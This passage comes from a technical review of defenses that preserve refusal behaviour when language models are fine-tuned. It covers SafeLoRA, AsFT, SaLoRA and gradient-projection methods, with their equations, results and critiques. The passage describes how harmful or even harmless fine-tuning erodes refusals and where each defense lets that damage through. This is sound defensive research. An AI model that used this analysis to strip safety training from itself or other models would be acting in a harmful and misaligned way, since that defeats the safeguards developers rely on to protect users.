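$C$ multiplies the update from the left, so it changes what the update writes to the next layer. A low cosine means that $C$ altered the update a lot, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that the update has moved away from the alignment directions. The threshold leaves the updates in most layers unchanged. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

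The matrix $C$ is a shortcut for the exact projection $\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$, which took about 250 times as long to compute. An exact projection keeps some directions whole and deletes the others, while $C$ multiplies each direction by $\sigma^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of $V$ along that direction. If $V$ has two directions with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, then $\lVert V\rVert_F = 1$, and $C$ keeps 64% of the update along one and 36% along the other. If $V$ were half as large, $C$ would keep only 32% and 18%. So $C$ can shrink the whole update as well as change its direction, and a smaller update does less damage whatever its direction.

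The exact version has the opposite problem, because if $V$ is square and has full rank, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and removes nothing from the update. Hsu and colleagues found that $\hat{C}$ did protect the model, so either their $V$ did not have full rank or rounding in the calculation removed some directions.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples and every layer was projected, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its responses at 1.055 on average with $C$ and 1.18 with $\hat{C}$. This is a weak test of the subspace, because the model had nothing useful to learn and discarding the whole update would also have kept it safe.

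In another test, they replaced the pretrained model in the formula for $V$ with a chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. The ratings were nearly the same, and they concluded that the pretrained model is a good enough stand-in. But the two versions of $V$ come from very different training, so the exact contents of $V$ may matter little. Replacing $V$ with a random matrix of the same size would help settle this.

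### A re-test of SafeLoRA

Du and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on Llama 2 with harder training data. The table gives their results in percent. Before training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 6.12%.

| Training data | ASR, ordinary LoRA | ASR, SafeLoRA | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, ordinary LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and Alpaca, with 100 harmful examples | 67.06 | 38.70 | 41.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
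| Reasoning and Alpaca only | 61.18 | 42.64 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 57.2 |
| School mathematics | 51.40 | 33.64 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.8 |

SafeLoRA reduced the ASR every time but never brought it close to the original. With only reasoning problems and Alpaca, it prevented 34% of the rise in ASR and lost 36% of the accuracy gain. For school mathematics, it prevented 39% of the rise and lost 33% of the gain. Scaling back the whole update could have a similar effect.

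The run with harmful examples is better evidence that the projection is selective, because the projection prevented 47% of the rise in ASR while losing only 9% of the accuracy gain. It helped most with plain harmful requests, where the average harmfulness rating fell from 2.96 to 1.74, while the rating for jailbreaks fell from 4.16 to 3.25. Oddly, the model trained on harmful examples ended up both safer and more accurate than the one trained without them. The projection may have affected different layers in the two runs, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

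*CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same $V$ more gently. It keeps the part of each update that lies in the estimated safety subspace and gradually shrinks the rest according to how little it overlaps with that subspace.

### Penalizing updates that leave the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, argue that SafeLoRA harms task performance because it projects some layers and leaves others alone, which disrupts features that the layers learned together. Their defense applies the constraint during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

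$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I-\hat{C})\,\Delta W\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $I-\hat{C}$ picks out the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction, so training penalizes only that part.

To justify this, Yang and colleagues moved the weights of three models along different directions and measured how far each model could move before it became unsafe. They took the harmful direction from fine-tuning on harmful examples. Compared with the harmful direction, the models could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction for Llama 2, 44 times for Qwen 2 and 67 times for Gemma 2. Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin".

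The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that harmful training moves a model in a dangerous direction, but not that every direction at right angles to $V$ is dangerous. Earlier work on safety basins, which this research builds on, found that models stay safe under moderate moves in random directions, and nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to $V$.

Yang and colleagues also report that the cosine between $V$ and a harmful update was about 0.0006, against 0.0085 for a random direction, and conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to a right angle with $V$. But two unrelated directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. The harmful updates are therefore about as close to a right angle as unrelated directions would be, and the 0.0085 for a random direction is unusually large. Updates from harmless training might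 give a cosine similar to that of the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues computed these updates too, but their table doesn't include the cosines.

If harmless updates are also nearly orthogonal to $V$, the penalty restricts ordinary learning too. This effect is greatest when $V$ is treated as a single direction, as in the basin experiments. Almost all of any update then lies outside $V$, so the penalty is practically a penalty on the size of the update.

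In the AsFT paper's own tests, the defense reduced harmful responses without lowering task accuracy. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a news classification task, with 0% to 20% harmful examples mixed in. Averaged over the five mixtures, the harmful-response rate was 21.5% after ordinary training, 6.8% with SafeLoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Task accuracy was 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8%, respectively. On school mathematics with 10% harmful examples, the harmful-response rates were 56.0%, 36.0% and 14.4%, and AsFT again had the highest accuracy.

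They also tried penalizing movement along $V$ instead of away from it, and the harmful-response rate stayed high at every penalty strength. They see this as proof that the direction of the constraint matters. But blocking one direction out of millions leaves training almost unconstrained, so the result would be the same if $V$ had nothing to do with safety. A more informative control would allow movement only along a random direction.

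*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* reports less favorable results for AsFT on six models trained on mathematics. The table gives the average ASR, mostly from jailbreaks, and the accuracy on the new task, both in percent.

| Model | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 | 5.3 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
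| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 | 0.9 | 45.9 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 | 3.4 | 12.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.7 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4 | 4.8 | 69.8 | 36.6 |

In five of the six models, AsFT lowered the ASR but also cut accuracy by a relative 38% to 64%. In Qwen 2.5, it did neither. Llama-2-7B-Chat's 19.7% accuracy is about what the model scores without fine-tuning, which Du and colleagues measured at 21.8% and Ponkshe and colleagues at 20% on the same kind of problems. AsFT seems to have mostly stopped the models from learning in this test.

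The doubtful results for SN-Tune come from the same comparison, so AsFT might do better with other settings. Still, these results make it hard to attribute AsFT's safety gains to the choice of direction.

### Keeping updates out of the safety features

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, take the opposite approach. They estimate which output patterns a layer produces when the model refuses harmful requests, and prevent the LoRA update from writing to them. Their method has three steps:

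1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with refusals through the original model, and collect each layer's outputs $Wh$.
2. Find the 32 strongest patterns in these outputs by a singular value decomposition, and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Train LoRA with a fixed matrix in front of it, so that the layer adds $(I - UU^{\top})BA\,h$ to its original output.

The fixed matrix removes any output the update would add along the 32 patterns. A layer with 4,096 outputs still has more than 99% of its output directions available for the new task.

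SaLoRA's constraint was motivated by an experiment with simple classifiers, trained on the features of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell refusals of harmful prompts from ordinary exchanges. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer when they were applied to models fine-tuned with LoRA, but stayed close to the original after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. The drop shows that LoRA changed the features, but they may still have contained the information in a form that the old classifiers couldn't detect.

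The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-16 updates. The test prompts are the 30% of AdvBench that Li, Si and colleagues did not use to build $U$.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
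| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

SaLoRA was the safest method on every model, and it didn't prevent learning. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% on eight tests with rank-16 SaLoRA, compared with 59.2% with LoRA. Its harmful response rate was 0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA.

However, SaLoRA also computes the starting values of $B$ and $A$ from the new task's data. With ordinary starting values, it learned the commonsense tasks less well than LoRA did. So blocking less than 1% of a layer's output directions made harmless tasks harder to learn. The 32 patterns probably include many that the model uses for any text, because the method picks the strongest patterns on harmful prompts, whether or not they are specific to those prompts.

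The Mistral result is also hard to explain as preservation, because the model became safer than it was before training. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that its safety features grew stronger relative to others that fine-tuning weakened, which would mean that SaLoRA does more than preserve the safety features.

Fine-tuning may also bypass the constraint, because changes to other activations can still alter what later layers write along the protected patterns, as with the $W_0\,\Delta h$ term in the CWAC argument.

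### How opposite constraints can both work

SafeLoRA and AsFT keep updates inside a subspace that consists of the directions in which post-training changed the weights. SaLoRA keeps them outside a different subspace, which consists of the outputs that the finished model produces when it refuses. Because the subspaces differ, both explanations could be right. If the subspaces were the same, SaLoRA would forbid exactly the updates that the other two encourage.

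Suppose a layer can write in three directions. The model uses direction 1 to signal that a prompt is harmful, post-training changed the weights mostly along direction 2, and direction 3 has nothing to do with safety. SaLoRA blocks only direction 1, while SafeLoRA allows only direction 2. Both keep the update from disturbing direction 1 and so preserve refusal, but SafeLoRA also blocks harmless learning along direction 3. This explanation holds only if direction 2 is safe to change. Measuring the overlap between the subspace SaLoRA blocks and the one SafeLoRA allows would be a simple check of whether the two are compatible.

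The directions in $V$ may not be safe to change, because a projection ignores sign and so treats movement along $V$ and movement against it alike. The update $-V$ would turn the chat model back into the pretrained one. For Llama 2, Ponkshe and colleagues report a harmfulness rating of 4.27 for the pretrained model and 1.74 for the chat model. Because $-V$ lies entirely inside the subspace, the exact projection would leave it unchanged and AsFT's penalty on it would be zero. The constraint therefore can't support the no-bypass claim, because it permits the most obvious way of undoing safety training.

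The constraints may instead protect refusal for reasons unrelated to where it is stored. SafeLoRA and AsFT may work mostly by limiting how much the model changes, as the lost accuracy in the re-tests suggests. This explanation fits SaLoRA less well, because its fixed matrix blocks little and the model still learned the task.

### Testing whether the directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues tested directly whether $V$ separates safety from other learning. They used the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each matrix, they selected the strongest directions of $V$, varying the share selected from 1% to 99%. They then fine-tuned each chat model and added only part of the update to the original weights, either the part inside the selected directions (parallel projection) or the part outside them (orthogonal projection).

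They compared the top directions with two random controls. One control was the same number of directions chosen at random from the directions of $V$, and the other was the top directions of a random matrix. This is a stronger test than the developers' comparisons for SafeLoRA, AsFT and SaLoRA described above, because the top directions and both controls constrain the same number of directions.

In the parallel experiment, one copy of each model was trained on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful examples. The share of the update's squared size that fell within a subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's number of directions. With both kinds of training, this share was about the same for the top directions of $V$ as for the two controls, so neither kind concentrated its changes in the top directions.

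However, changes along these directions had more effect. The table compares the results when half of the directions are kept. Accuracy is the percentage correct on school mathematics after mathematics training, and the harmfulness rating is measured on AdvBench after harmful training.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Whole update | Top half | Random half of $V$ | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
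| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 47 | 61 | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy | 61 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy | 13 | 36 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
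| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | 20 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

In all five models, the top half preserved more of both the useful and the harmful learning than either control. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions don't encode safety in particular.

This result counts against defenses that keep updates inside the subspace of $V$, because a random subspace of equal size would have let through less harm. The top directions may even favor harmful learning. In Llama 2, they preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 25% for the controls, while accuracy was only one point higher. We would expect this if harmful training partly reverses the changes made in post-training. But the pattern is clear in only some of the models, and the accuracy differences are small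 enough to be mostly rounding and noise.

Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned on a mix of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics problems, and tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the update along the top directions. As they deleted more directions, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Deleting the top directions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random ones, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

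The text for this experiment describes deleting the top directions, but the table is captioned as parallel projection, which keeps them. Accuracy and harmfulness in the table both rise toward those of the fully trained model as the share of directions grows, which fits the caption. The table therefore shows what happens when the top directions are kept, and the evidence about deleting them comes from the plotted curves. Two versions of the table also give different accuracies for one Qwen run, 55% and 52%.

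### Overlap between the subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace outside the top directions of $V$. If one existed, harmful training and alignment should both change it, though in opposite ways, and useful training should mostly leave it alone. They took the strongest directions of two updates, written as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and measured the overlap as

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

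where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles.

All pairs of subspaces overlapped more than random subspaces would. For the chat models in the main comparison, the largest overlap was between useful and harmful training. The overlap between harmful training and alignment was not the largest in any model or layer.

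This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with random controls. The useful and harmful updates both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while alignment started from the pretrained model and was a much longer process. The useful and harmful updates might resemble each other for these reasons alone, even if a safety subspace existed.

They repeated the measurement on activations, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with each other. This supports the suspicion that SaLoRA's 32 patterns are not specific to safety, because all prompts seem to share the strongest patterns in the activations. The result doesn't count against the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which comes from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and could be weak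 compared with the shared patterns. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given model, but deny that this makes them a stable subspace specific to safety.

### How far the negative result reaches

Several checks support the main finding. In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed across the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the harmfulness ratings don't reflect broken or overcautious models. Restricting the projection to single layers of the smallest Qwen model didn't separate safety from learning either.

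In the mixed-data runs, though, full training raised the harmfulness rating of the Qwen models by only 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. With an effect this small, we can't conclude much from differences of 0.05 between subspaces, and a modestly selective subspace could go unnoticed.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to isolate safety from the rest of post-training by training the pretrained Llama models on safe answers alone and using the resulting weight difference in place of $V$. This could have answered the objection that $V$ contains much more than safety, but the resulting models were barely safe. Their harmfulness ratings were 3.41 for Llama 3.2 1B and 3.54 for Llama 2 7B, against 2.80 and 1.74 for the official chat models. Because the weight difference produced so little refusal, it gives little evidence about where refusal is stored.

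The projections were also applied after training. A model trained under a constraint can learn the task in other ways, as SaLoRA's models did, so it may lose less accuracy. It might also learn a way to bypass the constraint.

The experiments cover linear subspaces taken from weight differences between finished models. They give good reason to reject the assumption behind SafeLoRA and AsFT that updates inside the subspace of $V$ are safe, and they are consistent with the modest results of both defenses in other groups' tests. They provide much less evidence about the output patterns that SaLoRA protects, or about subspaces that a defense builds from gradients during training.

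## Removing gradient components that conflict with safety

The subspace of $V$ stays fixed throughout training. Some newer defenses instead determine what to protect as the model trains. They compute a safety gradient, the gradient of a loss that is small when the model refuses harmful requests, and use it to correct training steps that would raise this loss.

### The basic operation

Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the customer's task loss and $g_s$ the safety gradient. A training step $-\eta g_u$ changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\,(g_u\cdot g_s)$. If the dot product is positive, learning the task also makes refusal slightly stronger. If it is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the defense replaces $g_u$ with

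$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its safety loss and task loss are $g_s = (3, 4)$ and $g_u = (2, -4)$. Their dot product is $6 - 16 = -10$, and $\lVert g_s\rVert^2 = 25$, so the defense adds $0.4 \times (3, 4)$ to $g_u$ and gets $g_u' = (3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $g_s$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the task loss by about 2.0 and raised the safety loss by about 1.0. The corrected step lowers the task loss by about 1.6 and leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. These estimates use the slopes at the current weights, so they are accurate only for small steps.

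Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the conflict between the task and safety gradients by their cosine. It was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even when all the data is harmful, removing the conflicting component takes away less than 3% of the task gradient's squared length.

Zhang and colleagues found more conflict in harmless data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradients for mathematics and database queries mostly had negative cosine similarity with the safety gradient. The two groups used different tasks and different safety losses, which may explain why their results differ.

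### Three ways of using the safety gradient

SafeGrad applies the formula above to the whole gradient at every step, using a batch drawn from 100 harmful prompts. Its safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the model in training, which measures how far the probabilities they give to the next token differ. After the projection, it also adds the safety gradient to the update:

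$$g = g_u' + \rho\,g_s,$$

with $\rho = 1$ by default. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero and there is nothing to project. Once the model has changed, $g_s$ pulls its answers to these prompts back toward the original ones.

Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), the defense that Zhang and colleagues propose, treats each weight matrix separately:

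1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of 64 examples, and the safety gradient on one fixed example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a two-sentence refusal.
2. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, take the ordinary training step.
3. Otherwise, find the $k$ strongest output directions of the safety gradient for each matrix by a singular value decomposition, with $k$ about 10, and put them in the columns of $U$.
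4. Replace the matrix's task gradient $G_u$ with $G_u - UU^{\top}G_u$.

SPF removes more of the gradient than SafeGrad does. SafeGrad removes a single direction in the space of all trainable weights, while SPF stops each matrix's output from changing along ten directions, even when the change would have helped refusal. SaLoRA's fixed matrix works the same way, but SPF chooses its directions again at every step where the gradients conflict.

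Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, leave the task gradient alone and correct the weights afterwards. Their method takes an ordinary task step to the weights $\theta^{+}$ and measures the safety loss $\ell$ there on one safe example. If $\ell$ is above a threshold $\tau$ of 0.2, it moves the weights back:

$$\theta = \theta^{+} - \alpha g_s, \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{\ell-\tau}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2},\ \eta_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

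A step of size $\alpha$ against $g_s$ lowers the safety loss by about $\alpha\lVert g_s\rVert^2$, so the first option in the bracket is the step size that would bring the loss back to the threshold. The second is a cap, which Chen and colleagues set to the learning rate, 0.00005. Suppose $\ell = 0.5$, which is 0.3 above the threshold, and $\lVert g_s\rVert^2 = 1{,}000$. Returning to the threshold would take $\alpha = 0.0003$, six times the cap, so the capped step lowers the loss by only 0.05. Whenever the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on a refusal, because its size equals the learning rate.

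| | SafeGrad | SPF | SPARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The task gradient, along one direction | Each matrix's task gradient, along about ten output directions | The weights, after an ordinary task step |
| When it acts | When the gradients conflict | When the gradients conflict | When the safety loss is above 0.2 |
| When it computes the safety gradient | At every step | At every step | After any step that leaves the safety loss above 0.2 |
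| Safety data | 100 examples by default, though 10 to 20 worked nearly as well | One example | 3% of the size of the training data |
| Also trains the model toward refusal | At every step | No | Whenever it acts |

All three groups trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its past size. This rescaling can change the update's direction so that it is no longer at a right angle to the safety gradient. On the first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate and uses only the sign of its gradient. In the two-weight example, it turns the projected gradient $(3.2, -2.4)$ into a move of $(-0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the safety loss by 0.1. In practice, then, projection reduces the conflict but doesn't completely remove it, and the proofs for SPF, which assume plain gradient descent, don't fully describe the experiments.

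### How well they preserve refusal

Zhang and colleagues trained three models for five epochs on each of three datasets. The Harm dataset contains 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | Training data | Before training | Ordinary training | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harm | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
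| | Database queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Harm | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| | Database queries | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harm | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
| | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| | Database queries | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

On the Harm dataset, all three models ended within half a point of where they began. A run that mixed the harmful examples with mathematics is more convincing, because it gave the model something useful to learn. Ordinary training gave Llama-3.1-8B an ASR of 97.4% and a mathematics accuracy of 84.9%, while SPF gave 0.0% and 84.7%. With SPF, then, the model learned the mathematics and kept refusing harmful requests.

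Zhang and colleagues say that the ASR quickly approaches zero on every dataset with longer training. This fits poorly with Mistral's ASR of 24.0% after five epochs on the Harm dataset, unless later epochs made the model much safer than it was originally.

In the SafeGrad paper, Yi and colleagues used smaller datasets of 1,000 examples. They trained Gemma-3-4B to label film reviews and varied the harmful share of the data from 5% to 25%. The harmful-response rate averaged 49.4% after ordinary training and 4.0% with SafeGrad, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data instead gave a rate of 3.1% with 5% harmful examples but 37.5% with 25%, while SafeGrad stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at every harmful share. Labeling reviews is the kind of easy task that Du and colleagues warned about, but SafeGrad also worked on school mathematics, where the rate averaged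 3.8%, compared with 33.2% for ordinary training.

Another group, Chen and colleagues, got much worse results from SafeGrad. They trained two models on mathematics with 10% harmful examples, using four sources for the harmful examples. Their ASR is the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini rated above 2 out of 5. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sources.

| Version | Qwen-2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
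|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 77.7 | 30.6 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 72.3 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 64.3 |
| SPARD | 9.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 | 71.2 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, SafeGrad prevented most of the learning of mathematics but failed to prevent most of the harm. With one of the harmful sources, the model's ASR was 98.4%, almost the same as without any defense. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Yi and colleagues did, since SafeGrad's projection is right only for small steps and should get worse as they grow. But the model, the data and the LoRA rank also differed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on science questions, SafeGrad kept the ASR at 20.6%, close to the original 19.0%.

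### Low-rank gradients and the single example

SPF can work with ten directions and one example only if the safety gradient is simple. Zhang and colleagues report two measurements that suggest it is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions of the safety gradient accounted for 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35% for the database-query gradient. The strongest directions from one safety example also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch, on the measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used.

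Safety gradients span few directions partly because refusals are short. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. A short question with a two-sentence refusal therefore can't produce more than a few dozen directions, whatever the model has learned about safety. Refusals also resemble each other, while worked solutions are long and varied. Zhang and colleagues compare safety only with mathematics and code. A fair comparison would use harmless answers that are as short and uniform as refusals, such as a stock greeting.

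*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It estimates curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move, from the gradients of 100 refusals and 100 science questions. The top direction accounted for 49% of the total curvature along the 64 strongest directions with refusals, and 27% with science questions. But these measurements come from a baseline model that had not yet been trained to refuse, so the concentration can't show where safety training stored refusal.

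The experiments on SPF itself are better evidence that a few directions matter. With $k = 10$, the ASR after training on mathematics and harmful examples was already close to zero, and with $k$ at 100 or more, mathematics accuracy dropped noticeably. Three different generic examples protected the model as well as an average over 64 examples. An example about one kind of harm, such as counterfeiting, protected fully against that kind but not always against others. So refusals seem to share some directions, while others depend on the subject. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run that removes ten random directions, or the ten strongest directions of an unrelated gradient.

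### Why a fixed projection goes stale

Zhang and colleagues could have computed the ten directions once and kept them. An invented example shows why this can fail. Let the refusal margin be

$$m = 3 + b\,c,$$

with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, and let the model refuse when $m$ is above 0. At the start $m = 3.1$. The gradient of $m$ is $(c, b) = (1, 0.1)$, so $b$ matters ten times as much as $c$. Suppose the new task pushes $b$ down and $c$ up by equal amounts, in the direction $(-1, 1)$. This would lower $m$, and projecting out the gradient leaves a move along $(-0.1, 1)$, which is at right angles to $(1, 0.1)$.

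After $t$ steps of $(-0.1, 1)$, the weights are $b = 0.1 - 0.1t$ and $c = 1 + t$, and the margin is

$$m = 3 + 0.1\,(1-t)(1+t) = 3 + 0.1\,(1-t^2).$$

| Steps $t$ | $b$ | $c$ | $m$ with the original projection | $m$ with the projection recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 7 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

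The values of $b$ and $c$ in the table are for the original projection. Every step was at right angles to the original gradient, but the model complies after six steps because the gradient changed as the weights moved. At $t = 6$ the gradient is $(7, -0.5)$, so a small decrease in $b$ weakens refusal seven times as much as it did at the start, and raising $c$ now weakens refusal instead of strengthening it.

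Recomputing the projection prevents this. After the first step, $b = 0$ and $c = 2$, so the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and later steps move only along $c$. From then on $b$ stays at 0 and $m$ stays at 3.0, however large $c$ becomes. The loss of 0.1 comes entirely from the first step, during which the gradient changed before the defense could recompute it.

Once the projection has removed the slope of the safety loss, the loss can rise only through curvature. If the curvature is at most $L_s$, moving a distance $D$ under a fixed projection can raise the safety loss by up to $L_sD^2/2$. Recomputing the projection after every step of length $s$ reduces this limit to $L_ssD/2$, because each of the $D/s$ steps adds at most $L_ss^2/2$. With a thousand steps, the limit is a thousand times smaller.

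Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this type for SPF. The rise in safety loss is limited by the learning rate times the total fall in task loss, plus a term for random variation between batches. The proof assumes that the projection removes the safety gradient completely, but the ten directions hold only about 85% of its squared norm. The bound also applies to the loss on the single safety example and does not directly cover other harmful requests.

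A fixed projection can work in practice. WSR-Tune, the defense in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, builds its coordinates only once, before training, yet it protected Llama-2-7B-Chat well through three epochs of fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. Such a run may not move the weights far enough to make the original directions outdated.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

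*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why fine-tuning updates that start at right angles to safety-sensitive directions may not stay that way. It first explains that many people expect fine-tuning to be safe because random changes to the weights would hardly ever damage refusal. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would put only about one part in 8 million of its squared length into a given set of 1,000 sensitive directions.

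Their theory adds three conditions. A few sensitive directions carry most of the curvature of refusal, the task gradient has almost no component along them at the start, and the curvature of the task loss bends the path of training toward them. Under these conditions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with at least the square of training time $t$, like the distance covered by an object under constant acceleration. If the acceleration is $\gamma$ and the sensitive directions have curvature $\lambda$, the damage is roughly

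$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac18\lambda\gamma^2t^4.$$

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by sixteen, though this result holds only for early training. It would explain why refusal can look unharmed for a while and then collapse, and why checking the gradients before training gives false reassurance.

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection and gradient filtering address only the first moment of training. This goes further than their theorem, which describes ordinary gradient descent without projection. If a defense removes the part of every update that lies in a fixed set of directions, the model never moves along them, and the drift that the theorem predicts can't happen. Such a defense can still fail as in the $b \times c$ example, because the directions that matter change. The criticism applies even less to SafeGrad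 and SPF, which recompute the safety gradient at every step. The theory also assumes that the original model is already perfect at refusing, so the gradient of the safety loss starts at zero.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that gradient conflict at the start of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much an example will damage refusal. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, choosing those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. All three damaged refusal about equally, with ASRs of up to 85.7% in models that had started near zero. The damage was far greater than Zhang and colleagues saw after training on thousands of mathematics problems, perhaps because Guo and colleagues had done their models' refusal training themselves. Screening a customer's data for conflicting examples would not have prevented this damage, but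 a check at every step might still catch the conflict when it appears, as it would with $c$ in the example.

Guo and colleagues also measured curvature before and after this training. In one matrix of the last layer, the largest curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions, while the middle layers became flatter. They think this is how refusal breaks. However, they estimate curvature from the size of the gradients, and the gradient of a refusal grows as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so the rise could be an effect of lost refusal as much as its cause. The measurements do show that the safety gradient changes during fine-tuning, most of all in the late layers.

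### What a successful projection shows

All the earlier defenses protect something specific, such as a set of neurons, a direction or a subspace. SafeGrad, SPF and SPARD instead protect the model's behavior on a few refusal examples, so the weights can change in any way that leaves this behavior intact. In the constructed example earlier, the margin was $m = a + b$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so a projection allows any move along $(-1, 1)$. After three steps of $(-1, 1)$, $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. The margin stays at 3 throughout, but refusal has moved entirely from one component to the other. Continued refusal under a gradient projection is therefore not evidence that refusal stays in one place.

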